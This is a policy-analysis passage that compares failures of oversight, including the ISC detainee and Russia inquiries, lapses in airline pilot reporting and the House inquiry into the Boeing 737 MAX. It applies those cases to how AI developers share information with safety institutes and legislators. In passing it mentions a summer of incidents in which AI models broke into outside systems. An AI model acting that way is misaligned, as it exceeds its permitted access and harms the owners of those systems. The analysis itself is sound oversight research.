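After the attacks of 11 September 2001, British intelligence officers questioned prisoners held by the United States and other allies, and some of those prisoners were being mistreated. The government set up an inquiry led by a retired judge but closed it in 2012 because the police were investigating related allegations. It then asked Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) to take over.

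The ISC reviewed about 40,000 documents and took 50 hours of oral evidence. But Theresa May, then prime minister, would not let it question officers who had been directly involved, except on terms that the committee considered too restrictive for a credible inquiry. The ISC stopped work and, in June 2018, published what it had.

The committee had already learned from the documents that, in 232 cases, British officers continued to supply questions or intelligence to allied services after they knew or suspected that a prisoner was being mistreated. It had also learned that MI5 or MI6 had paid, or offered to pay, towards a rendition (the transfer of a prisoner from one country to another without normal legal process) on three occasions. Without testimony from the officers, however, the committee could not establish what they had understood at the time or why they had carried on.

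The ISC had examined part of this subject before, when it was on better terms with the agencies. In 2007 it found no evidence that they had been complicit in "extraordinary rendition", in which the prisoner faces a real risk of torture. It later emerged that MI5 had not given the committee some relevant papers about one detainee, Binyam Mohamed. The committee learned far more from its later inquiry, which ended in a public dispute.

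The Justice and Security Act of 2013 had strengthened the committee's right to see documents, and by 2018 former prisoners' lawsuits had made many of the facts public, so the row itself doesn't explain why the committee learned more. Still, the comparison undermines the belief that good relations are enough for a committee to learn the most damaging information.

The ISC did not regain access to the officers. In July 2019 the government issued new rules for staff who deal with detainees held by other countries and refused to set up another judge-led inquiry.

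### The delayed Russia report

The ISC's next public quarrel was over the publication of its report on Russian threats to Britain. It had finished the inquiry by March 2019 and agreed the redactions with the agencies. On 17 October it sent the report to Boris Johnson, who had to approve its release. The committee said prime ministers usually responded within ten working days, but Johnson had still not cleared the report when Parliament dissolved in early November for an election. His office said such checks often took longer.

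Johnson approved publication in December, after winning the election. By then the old committee no longer existed, and Parliament did not appoint a new one until the following July. The new members published the report on 21 July 2020, within a week of their first meeting.

Because of the delay, people voted in a general election without having read the report, though its contents did not change. It contained some embarrassing material. MI5 had at first supplied six lines of text when the committee asked for written evidence about possible Russian interference in the 2016 Brexit referendum, and the report criticised the government for not having sought evidence of such interference.

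It is hard to tell whether Johnson acted out of mistrust. He may have wanted to avoid bad headlines before an election, a reason that would have applied even if he got on well with the committee. The ISC's weakness was that the prime minister could stop publication by doing nothing, and the delay ended only when a new committee was appointed.

In recent years the ISC has complained mainly that it depends on the Cabinet Office and has too few staff. Even if a government refuses a committee no documents, it can limit what the committee learns by keeping its budget small, because a committee with too few staff can read and check less of what the agencies send.

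### Pilots' safety reports at American airlines

Many American airlines run an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which pilots report their own mistakes. Suppose a pilot climbs above the altitude that air traffic control gave her and nobody else notices. She files a report, which goes to a panel with one member each from the airline, the pilots' union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If the mistake was not deliberate or criminal and the panel accepts the report, the FAA does not penalise her. The panel may recommend more training for her or a change to a confusing procedure.

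These programmes need the consent of the airline, the union and the FAA. American Airlines started an early one in 1994. In October 2008, during a bitter contract dispute, the company and its pilots' union failed to renew the programme. Programmes at Delta and its subsidiary Comair had already lapsed. Unions feared that managers would use the reports to discipline pilots, and managers suspected unions of using safety as leverage in negotiations.

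The FAA had no part in the contract dispute but still lost a source of information, much as AISI did in September 2026. Although the FAA could have fined the airline for breaking a safety rule, it could not have subpoenaed a report that a pilot had decided not to write.

Nobody seems to have published the number of reports before, during and after the lapse at American, so the size of the loss is unknown. This may be partly because the FAA did not collect enough detail. In 2009 the Transportation Department's inspector general complained that the agency could not use the programmes' data to analyse national trends. The closest comparison is Denmark, where incident reports fell by half after the contents of earlier ones became public, although Danish pilots feared publicity and prosecution rather than their employers.

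Some of the information probably still reached the authorities, because pilots could report to a confidential national system run by NASA, which receives tens of thousands of reports a year. But NASA removes the names before it shares a report, so an airline could not work out with the crew what had gone wrong.

American and its pilots agreed to revive the programme in 2009. That February, a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people, and the FAA began pressing airlines to adopt voluntary reporting. Political pressure may therefore have helped sustain the revived programmes as much as better labour relations did.

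### The House investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA had trusted Boeing enough to let the company's employees do much of the work of approving the aircraft. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know it.

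The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and published its final report in September 2020. By then it had held five public hearings and collected about 600,000 pages of records, by several routes, from Boeing, the FAA and others. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, and senior Republicans on the committee rejected some of its conclusions.

Boeing and the FAA supplied most of the pages in response to the committee's letters, without being forced to, but both knew that the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, could subpoena them. Boeing's records included a 2015 question from an engineer about whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The FAA's included a December 2018 analysis, which estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA had let the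 aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

Boeing released some of the most damaging records only under heavier pressure. In 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, told a colleague in an instant message that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. In February 2019 Boeing gave the exchange to the Justice Department, which was conducting a criminal investigation, but the FAA did not receive it until October, less than two weeks before Boeing's chief executive was due to testify to Congress. In January 2020 Boeing released more than 100 further pages of messages, in which employees mocked the regulator and the aircraft's design. A jury later acquitted Forkner of fraud.

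When Boeing settled with the Justice Department for $2.5 billion in 2021, the department stated that the company had delayed cooperating even with the criminal investigation for the first six months.

Other evidence came from employees. Ed Pierson, a former manager at the factory that built the MAX, told the committee that in 2018 he had urged his superiors to stop the production line because exhausted staff were making mistakes. A whistleblower supplied an internal survey from 2016, in which 39% of respondents reported undue pressure in their certification work. A request for documents about MCAS might have missed both the warning and the survey because neither was about the software.

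In November 2019, the FAA took back from Boeing the job of approving each new 737 MAX for flight. Congress passed a law in December 2020 rather than try to restore the old relationship. The law required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS and protected employees who report problems.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who fell out | Before | After | What restored the flow |
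|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and Mythos 5.1 | The US and British governments, though perhaps over who went first | AISI tested Anthropic's models before release | AISI could not test one model before release; Parliament learned of the gap | Talks with the US government and developers |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Each distrusted the other | Military use of Anthropic's models | CAISI still tested Mythos in April; parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 | Testing apparently never stopped; the label remained |
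| Detainee inquiry | The ISC and the prime minister | Documents and some witnesses | The committee published its findings but never heard key officers | Nothing |
| Russia report | The ISC and the prime minister | A finished report | Nothing public for nine months | A new committee |
| Airline reporting | Pilots' unions and managers | Pilots' reports to a joint panel | Only NASA's system remained | A new agreement, perhaps helped by political pressure |
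| 737 MAX | Congress and the FAA lost trust in Boeing | Boeing's own account of its aircraft | About 600,000 pages, plus evidence from employees | New legal duties |

The type of information explains the results better than the depth of the mistrust does. A breakdown in relations seems to do the most damage when somebody has to cooperate to create the information. Boeing's messages and the intelligence agencies' files already existed, so a committee could obtain them from people who did not want to share them. But a pilot's report does not exist until the pilot writes it, and AISI had no test result on Mythos 5.1 because it did not get the model in time.

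An AI developer already has logs, memos and test scores on file. It may have no record of an engineer's hunch that a model is behaving oddly, and it has no results from an outside evaluation it declined to host. If relations between Larkfield and a committee break down, a legal order could still produce the memo about rushed testing, but it would be much less useful for finding out what the engineer had decided not to write down.

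### Scandal as a rival explanation

Congress learned far more about Boeing after it stopped believing the company. But the 737 MAX crashes both destroyed that trust and created pressure to disclose, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot show whether mistrust itself led to more disclosure.

Suppose an AI developer, Larkfield, volunteers 20 useful facts a year to a committee. Then one of its models causes a disaster, relations collapse, and the company volunteers only five facts the next year. The disaster also leads to subpoenas, press investigations and leaks, which reveal another 25. The committee now has 30 facts, but it would have had 45 if it could have kept Larkfield's goodwill while applying the same pressure. If it compares the 30 only with the previous year's 20, it might wrongly conclude that hostility works.

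The same problem affects the evidence from 2026. OpenAI told legislators much more after the Hugging Face breach than before it, but Casar and Hawley would not have written their letters without the breach. OpenAI may also have notified an Australian state promptly partly because it was about to face a parliamentary hearing.

A quarrel that did not arise from a scandal would be better evidence. The lapse at American Airlines comes closest because the two sides were arguing over a contract. The official flow of reports stopped there, but this is also the case with no published count. AISI's loss of access is a less clear example. The institute had done nothing to offend the White House, but the US government made its request after a summer of incidents in which models had broken into outside systems, and concern about those incidents may explain its caution.

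Mistrust may also result from missing information, as when a company hides something and the overseer later finds out. FAA officials lacked important facts about MCAS years before relations with Boeing broke down. Mistrust does not explain that gap, because there was little of it at the time.

This section covers only six cases, from two countries, and they aren't independent. Both intelligence cases involve the same committee, and both AI cases involve the same company in the same year. Each case also became public when someone complained, sued, leaked or died, so these cases are more likely to end in disclosure than breakdowns in general. If Larkfield quietly stopped telling AISI about failed tests and nobody leaked the fact, there would be no letter or hearing to show that it had happened.
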